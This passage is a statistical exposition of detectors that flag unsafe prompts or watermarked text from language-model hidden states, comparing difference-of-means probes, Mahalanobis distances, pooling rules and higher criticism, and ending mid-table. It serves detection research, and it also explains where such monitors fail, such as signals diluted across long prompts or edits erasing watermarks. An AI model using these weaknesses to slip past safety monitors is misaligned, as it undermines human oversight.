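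A small example shows what the extra assumption can cost. Take two independent features. Safe inputs average (0, 0) and unsafe inputs average (2, 2). Within each class the first feature has variance 1 and the second has variance 9. For any direction w, the score of a random unsafe input minus that of a random safe one is Gaussian with mean w·δ and variance 2wᵀSw, where δ is the mean gap (2, 2). Therefore

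AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(2wᵀSw)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The difference of means uses w = (2, 2), which gives 8/√80 = 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.81. The linear discriminant divides each entry by the variance of that feature, so w = (2, 0.22), which gives 4.44/√8.89 = 1.49 and an AUROC of 0.93. At a 5% false-positive rate, recall is 35% for the difference of means and 68% for the linear discriminant. The difference of means does worse here than the first feature alone, which has an AUROC of 0.92.

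Shrinkage gives a range of scores between these two. At α = 1, the shrunken covariance is a multiple of the identity, so the linear discriminant becomes the difference of means. At α = 0.5, the variances in the example become 3 and 7, and the AUROC is 0.89. An operator with few examples has reason to shrink heavily, because errors in an estimated S⁻¹ can easily hurt detection more than the correction helps.

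On real prompts, the correction may improve detection only slightly. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, the linear discriminant beat the difference of means by only 0.5 to 0.8 points of F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The noisy directions in that data were presumably less aligned with the difference between the class means than in the example.

Both formulas also depend on how the operator collected the examples. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that the difference of means isolates the intended concept only when everything else has a similar average in both groups. If the unsafe examples are longer, or come from a different website, the direction will partly measure length or source. Matching the two sets on such features beforehand takes little effort and helps prevent this.

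### Distance from the normal mean

An operator who has only normal examples can still estimate p₀. For a single Gaussian,

log p₀(x) = −½(x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ) + constant,

so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by rarity, which is optimal if outliers are uniform in the space of hidden states.

Unsafe inputs in the two-feature example are not uniform, and yet the distance from the safe mean has an AUROC of 0.84. That beats the difference of means without using a single unsafe example, because the distance takes account of the variances. The scores disagree sharply on particular inputs:

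| Input | Difference of means | Linear discriminant | Distance from safe mean | Distance from nearer of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the safe average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2), the unsafe average | 8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| (0, 5) | 10 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| (−4, −4) | −16 | −8.9 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

The difference of means ranks (0, 5) above the average unsafe input, though such an input is three times as likely to come from the safe class. The linear discriminant ranks it correctly. It also gives (−4, −4) the lowest score in the table, which is correct if every input comes from one of these two classes but dangerous if this one comes from neither.

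AdaptiveGuard uses the score in the last column, which is the smaller of an input's distances to a safe mean and an unsafe mean. An input scores high if it is unlike both the safe and the unsafe training examples, so a familiar attack scores low. Subtracting the two distances instead gives 2·log r(x), which is again the linear discriminant up to a constant. An operator can therefore use the same two distances to find either unfamiliar inputs or unsafe ones, depending on the combination.

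The one-class Mahalanobis distance can perform poorly when many features have the same distribution in both classes, a weakness that the two-feature example does not show. If we add 766 such features to that example, for a total of 768 as in GPT-2, the distance includes a term for each, and its AUROC falls to about 0.53. The linear discriminant gives the added features no weight because their means do not differ, so its AUROC stays at 0.93 when the means and variances are known.

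### Several normal classes

Normal traffic often contains recognisable classes, such as the different requests that people make of a banking assistant. The nearest-class distance then measures how far an input lies from the closest one. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and class c makes up a share π_c of normal traffic, the density is proportional to

π₁·e^(−d₁(x)/2) + … + π_C·e^(−d_C(x)/2).

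The nearest-class distance keeps one term of this sum. It ranks inputs exactly as the density does when there is one class, but only approximately when there are several.

Ray states a stronger theorem, that the nearest-class distance is a monotone function of the log-density for any number of classes and is therefore optimal against uniform outliers. The proof does not establish this. It shows only that the log-density lies within a band around −½ times the nearest distance, and within that band the distance and the log-density can rank two inputs in opposite orders.

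A case with one feature shows the reversal. Suppose two equally common classes have means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The squared distance to the nearest mean is 1 for the input 0 and 0.81 for the input 1.9, so 1.9 counts as more normal by distance. But 0 counts as more normal by density, because both classes contribute to the density there. The density is proportional to 0.61 at 0 and 0.34 at 1.9.

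With C equally common classes, such a reversal can happen only if the two inputs' nearest-class distances differ by less than 2·log C, which is about 4.6 for ten classes. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) derives the exact score, the logarithm of the full sum, and compares it with the nearest-class distance on image classifiers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the exact score had an AUROC of 0.9323 and the nearest-class distance 0.9324. With CIFAR-100, the AUROCs were 0.8267 and 0.8270. The approximation is theoretically flawed, but it makes little difference when one class is much nearer than the rest.

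### Subtracting a background distance

The problem of the 766 useless features has a simple remedy. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, first split the distance into its parts. Along each principal direction j of the covariance, let λⱼ be the variance and lⱼ the input's offset from the mean. Then

d(x) = l₁²/λ₁ + l₂²/λ₂ + … .

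With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, only the 120 directions with the largest variance separated the two datasets. The remaining directions added about the same amount to the score for both, and their total obscured the difference.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to all the normal data, ignoring class labels. The covariance of this Gaussian is S plus the spread of the class means. In a direction where the classes share a mean, that spread is zero, so the two distances contain nearly the same term and these terms nearly cancel. The terms for directions in which the classes differ remain. In the CIFAR test, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.81.

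In terms of the likelihood ratio, the background Gaussian is a stand-in for p₁. Subtracting the log-densities of two Gaussians that each have their own covariance gives

2·log r(x) = d_normal(x) − d_background(x) + constant,

so the relative distance is optimal if normal inputs form one Gaussian cloud and outliers follow the background one. With several normal classes, taking the nearest brings back the approximation described above. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, apply the same algebra to a neighbouring problem. They fit one set of Gaussians to inputs that a classifier got right and another to inputs that it got wrong, and use the difference of distances to decide when it should decline to answer.

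Ren and colleagues tested the relative distance on text, using BERT, an early language model, and the assistant requests of CLINC150. Before fine-tuning, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 with the plain distance to 0.920. After they fine-tuned BERT to classify the requests, the relative distance no longer helped, scoring 0.976 against 0.979 for the plain one. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that fail to distinguish the classes. On DNA sequences, however, the relative distance still added 16 points after fine-tuning. In another DNA test, the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53 as training went on, while the classifier became more accurate.

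### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance on generated text

A model that writes summaries has no class labels to average over. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to such models, and many later detectors for text use its results as the baseline.

They used PEGASUS, a summarising model fine-tuned on BBC news. They averaged the final hidden states of the part of the model that reads the article, and fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC articles and a background Gaussian to 10,000 pages of general web text. For comparison they trained a logistic regression to separate the same two sets, and they also scored each summary by its perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to the tokens it produced. These were the AUROCs:

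| Text to catch | Perplexity of summary | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Articles from 38 publications | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Forum threads | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

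Perplexity failed on the cases that mattered most, usually ranking outlier articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as more normal than BBC news. The model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can have low perplexity but is useless as a summary. Perplexity did no better in translation, where its AUROCs were between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets.

The plain Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on dialogue but weak on news from other publishers. Computing it from the hidden states of the summary instead of the article raised the AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail from 0.651 to 0.944. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is because bad summaries contain repetition and irrelevant text, which makes them look very different from the human-written summaries used for fitting. In translation, the relative distance worked better on most test sets when computed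 from the input instead of the output.

Logistic regression did best on the two news collections, even though it can learn only a linear rule. The relative distance has the same form when the covariances are equal and can be curved when they are unequal, but this flexibility helps only if the distributions are Gaussian. Logistic regression fits the boundary directly, without assuming anything about their shape. The relative distance, however, scored other news between BBC articles and dialogue, whereas logistic regression gave the other news and the dialogue similar scores. A graded score is useful to an operator who wants to accept slightly unfamiliar inputs and reject very unfamiliar ones.

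In the translation tests, replacing one background collection of web sentences with another changed the AUROC of the relative distance by at most 0.05 on eight of the nine sets. On the ninth, legal text, it fell from 0.39 to 0.27, both below chance. The model translated legal text better than held-out text from its own training source, so accepting legal text would have done little harm for an operator who cared about translation quality.

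Perplexity predicted the quality of summaries moderately well on BBC news, and combining it with the relative distance predicted human ratings across all the collections better than either score did alone. Perplexity measures uncertainty about what to write, while the relative distance measures how unfamiliar the text is.

### Normalising the length of the features

Samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie in a thin shell, so their lengths hardly vary. A vector with 1,024 independent Gaussian entries of mean 0 and variance 1 almost always has a length between 30 and 34. Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that the feature vectors of many image classifiers vary in length far more than the fitted Gaussians predict, both within and between classes.

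If the class mean is at zero, doubling a vector quadruples its Mahalanobis distance. In the SwinV2 model, long vectors received high scores and short ones low scores, whether or not they were outliers. Many outliers had short vectors, so they passed as normal. Plain black or single-colour images are a typical case, because they produce weak activations throughout the network.

The remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length,

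x → x/‖x‖,

before computing the means and the covariance, and again when scoring. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 image models with five collections of outliers. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, the average share of outliers missed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. For one SwinV2 model it fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. The relative distance gained less, going from 41.8% to 38.9%, so after normalisation the plain distance was the better of the two.

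Normalisation helped in 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular data augmentation recipe, whose lengths were already close to what a Gaussian predicts. In one of these two, normalisation raised the share of missed outliers from 25.7% to 28.3%. This supports the explanation, because these two models had little for normalisation to correct. All these experiments used images, so they don't show whether language models gain as much. An operator can look at the spread of lengths among normal prompts and compare the score fitted with and without normalisation.

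### The case for a fixed score

A difference of means for a model with 4,096-entry hidden states consists of 4,096 numbers and a threshold. Fitting it involves no learning rate, stopping point or random seed, so two people using the same examples and layer get the same detector. With a few hundred labelled prompts, which is all many operators have, the method has little capacity to overfit. The Mahalanobis distance also needs a covariance matrix with millions of values, but fitting it still takes only one pass over the data.

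The one-class versions need no unsafe examples. Ganguly and colleagues' detector also models only acceptable text, and they report that it generalizes to new domains and languages. They run it inside vLLM, a program for serving language models, with minimal overhead.

Updating is simple as well. If a class mean μ comes from n examples, a new example x changes it to

μ + (x − μ)/(n + 1),

and a similar running total serves for the covariance. An operator can add a new kind of normal request by computing one more mean, or remove a mislabelled example by subtracting its contribution. A trained network usually needs retraining for either, followed by a fresh round of tests.

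A squared Mahalanobis distance adds up an input's squared distances from the mean along each direction, measured in standard deviations, so an engineer investigating a false alarm can list the directions that contributed most. The operator can also test the Gaussian assumption. If normal inputs are Gaussian in 768 dimensions, their squared distances should average 768, and about 5% should exceed 834. If 20% of held-out normal prompts exceed 834, the Gaussian fit is wrong, and the operator learns this before any attack. Setting the threshold from held-out prompts still gives the right false-positive rate, but it doesn't correct how the score ranks inputs.

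These advantages matter most when the classes are distributed roughly as assumed. If unsafe prompts vary more than safe ones, or fall into several clusters, the log-ratio is no longer linear, so a single direction no longer gives the best score.

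## When theory predicts that an adaptive score will win

The likelihood ratio r(x) determines whether a single direction is enough. Near x, the best score weights each feature by how fast log r(x) rises with it, and the gradient ∇log r(x) lists these rates. If the gradient points along the same direction w at every x, moving x at right angles to w doesn't change the ratio. Then log r depends only on w·x and never falls as w·x rises, so the fixed score w·x gives the best possible ranking. Conversely, if w·x ranks inputs exactly as the ratio does, then log r(x) = h(w·x) for some increasing function h, and the gradient is h′(w·x)·w, a multiple of w everywhere.

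The gradient's length may vary as long as its direction stays the same. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, both are constant, so an adaptive score offers no advantage.

When the gradient's direction varies across inputs, every fixed set of weights ranks some inputs wrongly, and a score whose weights depend on the input can do better. The size of the improvement depends on how much the direction varies among the inputs that actually occur, and on whether the operator has enough examples to estimate the extra weights.

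### Classes with different spreads

If safe and unsafe hidden states are Gaussian with different covariances S₋ and S₊, the gradient is

∇log r(x) = S₋⁻¹(x − μ₋) − S₊⁻¹(x − μ₊).

The terms in x cancel only if the covariances are equal. Otherwise the gradient changes with x, and log r is quadratic.

Take two independent features. On the first, unsafe prompts average 1 and safe prompts 0, with variance 1 in both classes. On the second, both classes average 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for safe prompts and 3 for unsafe ones. Then

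log r(x) = x₁ + (4/9)·x₂² + constant,

and the gradient is (1, 8x₂/9). At x₂ = 3 the second feature has a weight of 2.67, at x₂ = −3 it has a weight of −2.67, and at x₂ = 0 it has none. A fixed direction has to give it one weight for all inputs. The best choice is zero, which yields an AUROC of Φ(1/√2) = 0.76. The quadratic score reaches 0.88.

An operator can get this gain without training, by fitting a covariance to each class and subtracting one Mahalanobis distance from the other. This fixed formula follows the gradient as its direction changes from input to input. But estimating the unsafe class's covariance takes thousands of unsafe examples, which few operators have.

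### Several kinds of harm

A policy may prohibit help with cyberattacks, fraud and weapons, and there is no reason why these should shift the hidden state in the same direction. Suppose type k makes up a share π_k of unsafe prompts and has its own likelihood ratio r_k against safe prompts. Then r(x) = π₁r₁(x) + … + π_K·r_K(x), and

∇log r(x) = Σ_k γ_k(x)·∇log r_k(x), where γ_k(x) = π_k·r_k(x)/r(x).

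The weight γ_k(x) is the probability that x belongs to type k, given that it is unsafe. If the safe class and all the unsafe types are Gaussian with the same covariance, each ∇log r_k is a constant vector. The best score therefore mixes K fixed directions in proportions that depend on the input.

In an extreme case with one feature, safe inputs have mean 0 and two equally common harm types have means 2 and −2, all with variance 1. The unsafe mean is also 0, so the difference of means is zero and a score based on it detects harm no better than chance. The gradient of the log-likelihood ratio is 2·tanh(2x), which is close to 2 for clearly positive inputs and −2 for clearly negative ones. The likelihood ratio rises with distance from zero, so |x| is the best score.

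To find its AUROC, let U be an unsafe input of the first type and Z a safe one. |U| exceeds |Z| exactly when U − Z and U + Z have the same sign. These two quantities are independent, each with mean 2 and variance 2, so

AUROC = Φ(√2)² + (1 − Φ(√2))² = 0.849 + 0.006 = 0.855.

By symmetry, the second type gives the same value. If only the first type existed, the score x would have a higher AUROC, 0.921, because it would only need to detect inputs on one side.

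A single direction can work poorly even when the types do not lie opposite each other. Suppose there are ten equally common types, each shifting the hidden state by three standard deviations in its own direction, at right angles to the others. Each type lies only 3/√10 = 0.95 standard deviations along the average shift. Scoring inputs along the average shift gives an AUROC of 0.75, and no other single direction does better. Taking the highest of ten separate scores, one for each type, raises the AUROC to 0.92.

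The weights γ_k cannot serve as a score themselves, because they indicate which unsafe type fits an input best but not whether any type fits it well. With types at 2 and −2, a safe input at x = 1 would be 98% likely to belong to the first type if it were unsafe, yet r(1) is only 0.51. Morteza and Li illustrate the same problem with two normal classes at those positions. A classifier's confidence in the most likely class is near 1 for inputs above 4 or below −4, where normal data are scarce.

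### One strange token or many slightly odd ones

The same reasoning applies to pooling. Suppose a detector gives every token a score xⱼ with mean 0 and variance 1 on normal prompts, the scores of a prompt's 400 tokens are independent, and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of normal prompts. The mean of the 400 scores has a standard deviation of 1/20, so its threshold is 2.326/20 = 0.116. The threshold t for the maximum must satisfy Φ(t)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.99, which gives t = 4.05.

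If one token in an unsafe prompt shifts by 5, the mean moves by only 5/400, or a quarter of its standard deviation, and thresholding the mean gives a recall of Φ(0.25 − 2.326) = 1.9%. The shifted token alone exceeds the threshold for the maximum, 4.05, about 83% of the time. If every token shifts by 0.1 instead, the mean moves by two standard deviations, and thresholding it detects 37% of unsafe prompts, while thresholding the maximum detects 1.5%.

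| Change in an unsafe prompt | Mean | Maximum | Eight or more tokens above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token shifts by 5 | 1.9% | 83% | 1.3% |
| Twenty tokens shift by 2 | 37% | 34% | 64% |
| All 400 tokens shift by 0.1 | 37% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The last column shows results for a rule that flags a prompt if it contains at least eight unusual tokens. This rule performs best in the middle row, even though its false-positive rate is only 0.4%. The mean performs the same in the second and third rows because the total shift is 40 in both.

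The likelihood ratio explains the first and last rows. When every token shifts by δ, the log-ratios of the tokens add up:

log r = δ·(x₁ + … + xₙ) − nδ²/2.

This rises with the mean, so mean pooling is optimal. When one token at an unknown position shifts by θ, each position is equally likely and the ratios themselves are averaged:

r = (1/n)·(e^(θx₁ − θ²/2) + … + e^(θxₙ − θ²/2)).

Differentiating log r with respect to xⱼ gives

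θ·aⱼ, where aⱼ = e^(θxⱼ)/(e^(θx₁) + … + e^(θxₙ)).

These aⱼ are softmax weights, the same kind an attention probe computes. When θ is large, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, so the score behaves like the maximum. When θ is small, the weights are nearly equal and the score behaves like the mean. The shift an operator expects therefore determines how much the pooling should concentrate on the highest-scoring tokens.

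An attention probe is still not identical to the best score. The logarithm of the averaged ratio can be written as

log r = θ·(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ) + H(a) + constant,

where H(a) = −Σⱼ aⱼ·log aⱼ is the entropy of the weights, which is zero if one token has all the weight and log n if all tokens share it equally. The simplest attention probe computes only the weighted sum. Pooling with the logarithm of the summed exponentials includes the entropy term automatically.

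Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, prove that the advantage can grow with the number of tokens, L. In their model, every token is a vector of Gaussian noise, and positive examples have a fixed signal vector of length θ added to a few tokens at varying positions. As L grows, a linear classifier on the mean-pooled vector needs θ to grow at least as fast as √L. Attention with the best parameters can make the error vanish if θ stays above √(2·log L) by a constant factor. For 10,000 tokens, √L is 100 and √(2·log L) is 4.3.

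This result depends on the softmax. Barnfield and colleagues also considered weights φ(q·xⱼ) that each depend on a single token, where φ is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1 and is positive at zero. This model again needs a signal of order √L. About half of the noise tokens have a positive q·xⱼ, so they keep a weight of at least φ(0) however strong the signal is in other tokens. In a softmax, one very high score lowers all the other weights. The theorem does not rule out functions with an adjustable cut-off, like the one in the last column of the table.

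Training can find such weights. Barnfield and colleagues prove that two gradient steps are enough to align q with the signal, and that the cosine between them approaches 1 in absolute value as the number of examples per dimension grows. But with some learning rates the cosine can be negative, and the probe then learns to ignore the tokens that matter.

### Higher criticism

Counting tokens above 2.5 worked because someone who knew the answer chose the cut-off, whereas a statistic called higher criticism tries all cut-offs. John Tukey introduced the idea with the example of a psychologist who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

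Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned this into a general test. Convert each token score into a p-value, the probability that a normal token would score at least as high, and sort the p-values from smallest to largest as p₍₁₎, …, p₍ₙ₎. At the i-th p-value, the share of tokens at least this extreme is i/n and the expected share is p₍ᵢ₎. Higher criticism is the largest standardised excess,

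HC = max over i of √n·(i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎·(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

usually taken over the smaller half of the p-values or fewer. In the twenty-token example, a normal prompt has 2.5 tokens above 2.5 on average and an unsafe one has 8.5. The excess is 3.8 standard deviations, compared with two for the mean.

Donoho and Jin analysed what happens as n grows if a share n^(−β) of the observations shifts by √(2ν·log n). The exponent β measures how rare the signal is, and ν measures its strength. For β between ½ and 1, the likelihood ratio can separate the two cases almost perfectly if ν exceeds

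- β − ½, when β is at most ¾;
- (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above ¾.

Below that boundary, every test fails. Higher criticism succeeds wherever the likelihood ratio test does, and it doesn't require knowing β or ν. A test based on the maximum needs ν above (1 − √(1 − β))² across the whole range of β, so it matches the best test only for very rare signals. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, fails for any β above ½ when the shift is no larger than √(2·log n).

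Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, found the same division in regression problems. Analysis of variance, which pools evidence across all coefficients, is essentially optimal for β up to ½, under some conditions on the data. Looking for individually significant coefficients is optimal for β from ¾ upwards, and higher criticism is optimal over the whole range above ½. For 400 tokens, this roughly favours averaging if more than √400 = 20 tokens carry the signal, the maximum if fewer than 400^(1/4), or about 4, do, and a counting method such as higher criticism in between.

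Donoho and Jin show that, for weak signals, the most informative cut-off is twice the shift. If some tokens shift by 1, 50% of them exceed 1, compared with 16% of normal tokens. Only 16% of the shifted tokens exceed 2, but just 2.3% of normal tokens do, so the ratio between the two shares rises from about 3 to about 7.

These results hold in the limit of very large n, and convergence can be extremely slow. For β = ½ and ν = 0.05, where the adaptive score eventually succeeds in theory, Donoho and Jin calculate that the expected excess at the best cut-off is only 1.64 for a million observations and 2.29 for ten billion. Noise alone typically produces a maximum of about 2.50 with ten billion observations.

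The formula above can also cause false alarms, because the smallest p-value in normal data is sometimes tiny by chance. Its term alone exceeds 10 about 1% of the time, and a threshold high enough to allow for this would miss the twenty-token example. Donoho and Jin recommend ignoring p-values below 1/n, which removes most of these false alarms and keeps the large-sample guarantee.

### A theorem about sums, from watermark detection

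Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, applied this theory to text. A watermark is a statistical signal that a provider hides in a model's output using a secret key. In the Gumbel-max watermark, which OpenAI has implemented internally, the key yields a number Y between 0 and 1 for every token. Y is uniformly distributed in human-written text but tends to be close to 1 in watermarked text. Editing breaks the link between the text and the key, so Y becomes uniform again for the edited tokens and for some of those that follow them.

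Suppose a share n^(−p) of the n tokens still carries the watermark after editing. The more certain the model was about its next token, the weaker the signal in those tokens. Let Δ = n^(−q) be the probability that the model gave to everything except its first choice. Li and colleagues prove that the likelihood ratio can detect the watermark almost perfectly if q + 2p < 1, and that no test works if q + 2p > 1. They also prove that, for almost any non-decreasing score h(Y) that does not depend on the unknown p and q, adding up the score over all tokens succeeds only if q + p < ½. If q + p > ½, the false-positive and miss rates of such a sum-based rule add up to 1 in the limit, which is no better than flagging at random.

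Counting the informative values of Y explains the two boundaries. When a watermarked model chooses between two tokens, it picks the less likely one with probability Δ. In that case, Y is almost always within a few multiples of Δ from 1. Otherwise, Y is nearly uniform. The text therefore contains about n·n^(−p)·n^(−q) = n^(1 − p − q) informative values.

A sum over all tokens has random variation of order √n, so the informative values stand out only if 1 − p − q exceeds ½, or p + q < ½. A count restricted to values within Δ of 1 includes only about nΔ tokens of human-written text, so its random variation is of order √(nΔ) = n^((1 − q)/2). Because the count leaves out tokens that contribute only noise, it succeeds under a weaker condition, that 1 − p − q exceeds (1 − q)/2, or q + 2p < 1.

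The likelihood ratio requires knowing the surviving share and the model's probabilities for every token. Li and colleagues' test, Tr-GoF, reaches the same boundary without this information. It compares the distribution of the p-values with a uniform one at every cut-off. Higher criticism is a special case of Tr-GoF.

In experiments with OPT-1.3B, Tr-GoF's advantage over sum-based rules depended on how predictable the text was. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, where the model nearly always outputs the most likely token, sum-based rules missed about 60% of unedited 400-token watermarked texts at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best version of Tr-GoF missed about 30%. At a temperature of 0.7, and with random edits, summing −log(1 − Y) had a miss rate 0.02 lower than Tr-GoF's on average. That function gives very large values to tokens with Y near 1, which presumably makes up for much of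 the dilution in texts of ordinary length, but the theorem ignores such logarithmic factors.

A sum-based rule can be optimal when every token carries the watermark. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) derives the best sum-based rule for this case, which is optimal against the worst case if the operator sets Δ correctly. The rule loses this optimality once edits remove the signal from some tokens.

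A detector can average the likelihood ratio over several guesses about the signal instead of searching over cut-offs. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (Ma, 2026) averages over the watermark's strength and the ways a model might spread probability among less likely tokens. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this gives the highest average recall under the chosen weights, though not the highest recall against each possibility. In simulations, the averaged score's miss rate was at most 0.8 percentage points above that of the best rule tested, compared with 9.6 points for a version with a narrower assumption about the less likely tokens. On text from two real models, it beat the narrower version, but the best existing score generally had a higher AUROC than either.

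### What carries over to hidden states

The argument against diluting a rare signal applies equally to harmful content in a long prompt. The optimality results are harder to transfer, because a watermark detector has information that a safety detector lacks.

The secret key fixes the distribution of Y in human-written text, so the p-values are exact. But nobody knows the distribution of a probe's token scores on normal prompts, and its upper tail matters most, because the threshold of 4.05 for the maximum corresponds to one normal token in 40,000. Setting the threshold from the maxima of held-out normal prompts avoids estimating this tail, but it cannot restore recall if normal tokens sometimes score very high. If a rare symbol appears in 2% of normal prompts and always scores 8, the threshold has to be at least 8. A harmful token whose score is shifted up by 5 then exceeds 8 in only about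 one prompt in 700.

Token scores are also dependent, since each hidden state draws on the tokens before it. Even slight dependence can ruin an average. If every pair of the 400 scores has a correlation of 0.01, the variance of their mean is

(1 + 399·0.01)/400 = 0.0125,

about five times the value for independent tokens. An operator who kept the old threshold of 0.116 would get false alarms on 15% of normal prompts instead of 1%. With a corrected threshold, recall in the case where all tokens shift by 0.1 falls from 37% to under 8%. The same correlation barely affects the maximum, though stronger or more local dependence might. The guarantees for higher criticism in Donoho and Jin's model assume independence, and *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites separate work on strong dependence and correlated noise.

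Dependence between tokens can also help. A harmful phrase may change the hidden states of later tokens, which spreads the signal and favours averaging. It may even make the last token sufficient. The number of tokens that carry the signal therefore depends on the model and the layer, and cannot be determined from the wording of the prompt alone.

### The price of estimating more

So far the best weights were known. In practice an operator estimates them, and each additional direction needs data of its own.

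Consider the difference of means with identity covariance, d dimensions, n examples per class and a true gap of length g between the means. The estimated direction is ŵ = δ + e, where δ is the true gap and e is noise. Each of the two averages has variance 1/n in every coordinate, so e has variance 2/n per coordinate and an expected squared length of 2d/n. The noise is almost at right angles to δ, which gives ŵ·δ ≈ g² and ‖ŵ‖ ≈ √(g² + 2d/n). The separation between the classes, in standard deviations of the score, is therefore about

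g² / √(g² + 2d/n).

For g = 3 and d = 4,096, the separation is 2.17 with 1,000 examples per class and 0.94 with 100. The AUROCs are 0.94 and 0.75, compared with 0.98 for the true direction. Splitting 1,000 examples per class into ten parts and fitting a separate direction to each therefore reduces the separation by more than half. Using the same 1,000 safe examples for all ten directions avoids part of this loss, giving a separation of 1.22 and an AUROC of 0.81.

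If the ten parts all shift the hidden state in the same direction, splitting them gains nothing to offset this loss. The ten harm types at right angles are the most favourable case for splitting, since a single direction suits none of them. The same calculation gives these AUROCs:

| Data for fitting | One direction for all types | Highest of ten scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 safe examples, 100 of each type | 0.58 | 0.63 |
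| 10,000 safe examples, 1,000 of each type | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| True means known | 0.75 | 0.92 |

With 100 examples of each type, ten directions are hardly better than one, even though the true gradient changes direction as much as possible. Almost the full advantage appears with 1,000 examples of each type. So if an adaptive score gives no improvement on a small dataset, that is little evidence about whether one direction would be enough in principle.

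Reducing the dimension often helps more than collecting examples. If 50 features retained the whole gap, 100 examples per class would give a separation of 2.85. Chen and colleagues' sparse features are one attempt at this. Attention also adds relatively few parameters, since the simplest attention probe adds only one vector, q, to the single direction v and uses both for every token.

### Closed-form and trained classifiers

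A related trade-off exists between two ways of fitting the same linear rule, the closed-form linear discriminant and trained logistic regression. Efron (1975) compared them on Gaussian classes with equal covariance, where both converge to the best possible rule. Logistic regression typically needed about one and a half to two times as many examples to come equally close to the minimum error, because it does not use information about how the inputs are distributed within each class, which is useful when the Gaussian assumption is true.

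Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, restate Efron's formula for the excess error, the amount by which a fitted rule's error rate exceeds the minimum. For two equally common classes separated by a Mahalanobis distance of 3, the linear discriminant's excess error is about 0.14·d/n, where n is now the total number of examples. With 100 features and 1,000 examples, that adds 1.4 percentage points to a minimum error of 6.7%. Efron's range would put logistic regression's excess error between 2.1 and 2.8 points. McLachlan and Byth (1979) compared total error rates and found logistic regression only slightly worse. The two results are compatible because doubling a small excess error changes the total error very little.

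The choice of loss can matter as much as whether to train at all. Lee and Wang found that a support vector machine, which penalises only examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, typically loses 33% to 60% of the linear discriminant's efficiency on such data. Boosting, which penalises badly misclassified examples exponentially, loses 50% to 80%. A smoother version of the support vector machine was more efficient than logistic regression.

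Because real hidden states are not exactly Gaussian, the two methods converge to different rules. Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which models each class but treats the features as independent within it. For continuous features, this amounts to a linear discriminant with a diagonal covariance. With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error at least as low, because it approaches the best linear rule whatever the distributions are. It needs on the order of d examples to get close, where d is the number of features, while naive Bayes can approach its own, possibly higher, error with on the order of log d. Ng and Jordan therefore expected naive Bayes, the closed-form method, to do better on small datasets and logistic regression to overtake it on larger ones, and they reported this pattern in repeated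 experiments.

The logarithm looks inconsistent with the calculation above, in which 100 examples were far too few for 4,096 dimensions. The difference lies in what happens to the gap. Ng and Jordan assume that a constant fraction of the features is informative, so each new feature adds to the gap. If g² = c·d for some constant c, the separation becomes

g / √(1 + 2/(c·n)),

and the relative loss no longer depends on d. If the gap stays at 3 while uninformative features accumulate, the loss grows with every feature. Which description fits a given model's hidden states is an empirical matter, and the answer may differ between kinds of harm.

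Xue and Titterington, in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the comparison with simulated and real data and concluded that the two regimes may not be reliable. They argue that the choice between generative and discriminative classifiers depends on how confident one is in the assumed distribution of the inputs. Confidence in a Gaussian assumption would have been misplaced in the summarisation tests by Ren and colleagues, where logistic regression beat a difference of Gaussian distances on news from other publishers.

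## Letting the input decide which tokens count

Pooling is the first step at which a detector can adapt to what a prompt contains. Write sⱼ = w·xⱼ for the score that a linear probe gives to token j. The common pooling methods differ in how they weight these token scores:

| Pooling | Weights | What the input decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/n for every token | Nothing |
| Last token | 1 for the final token | Nothing |
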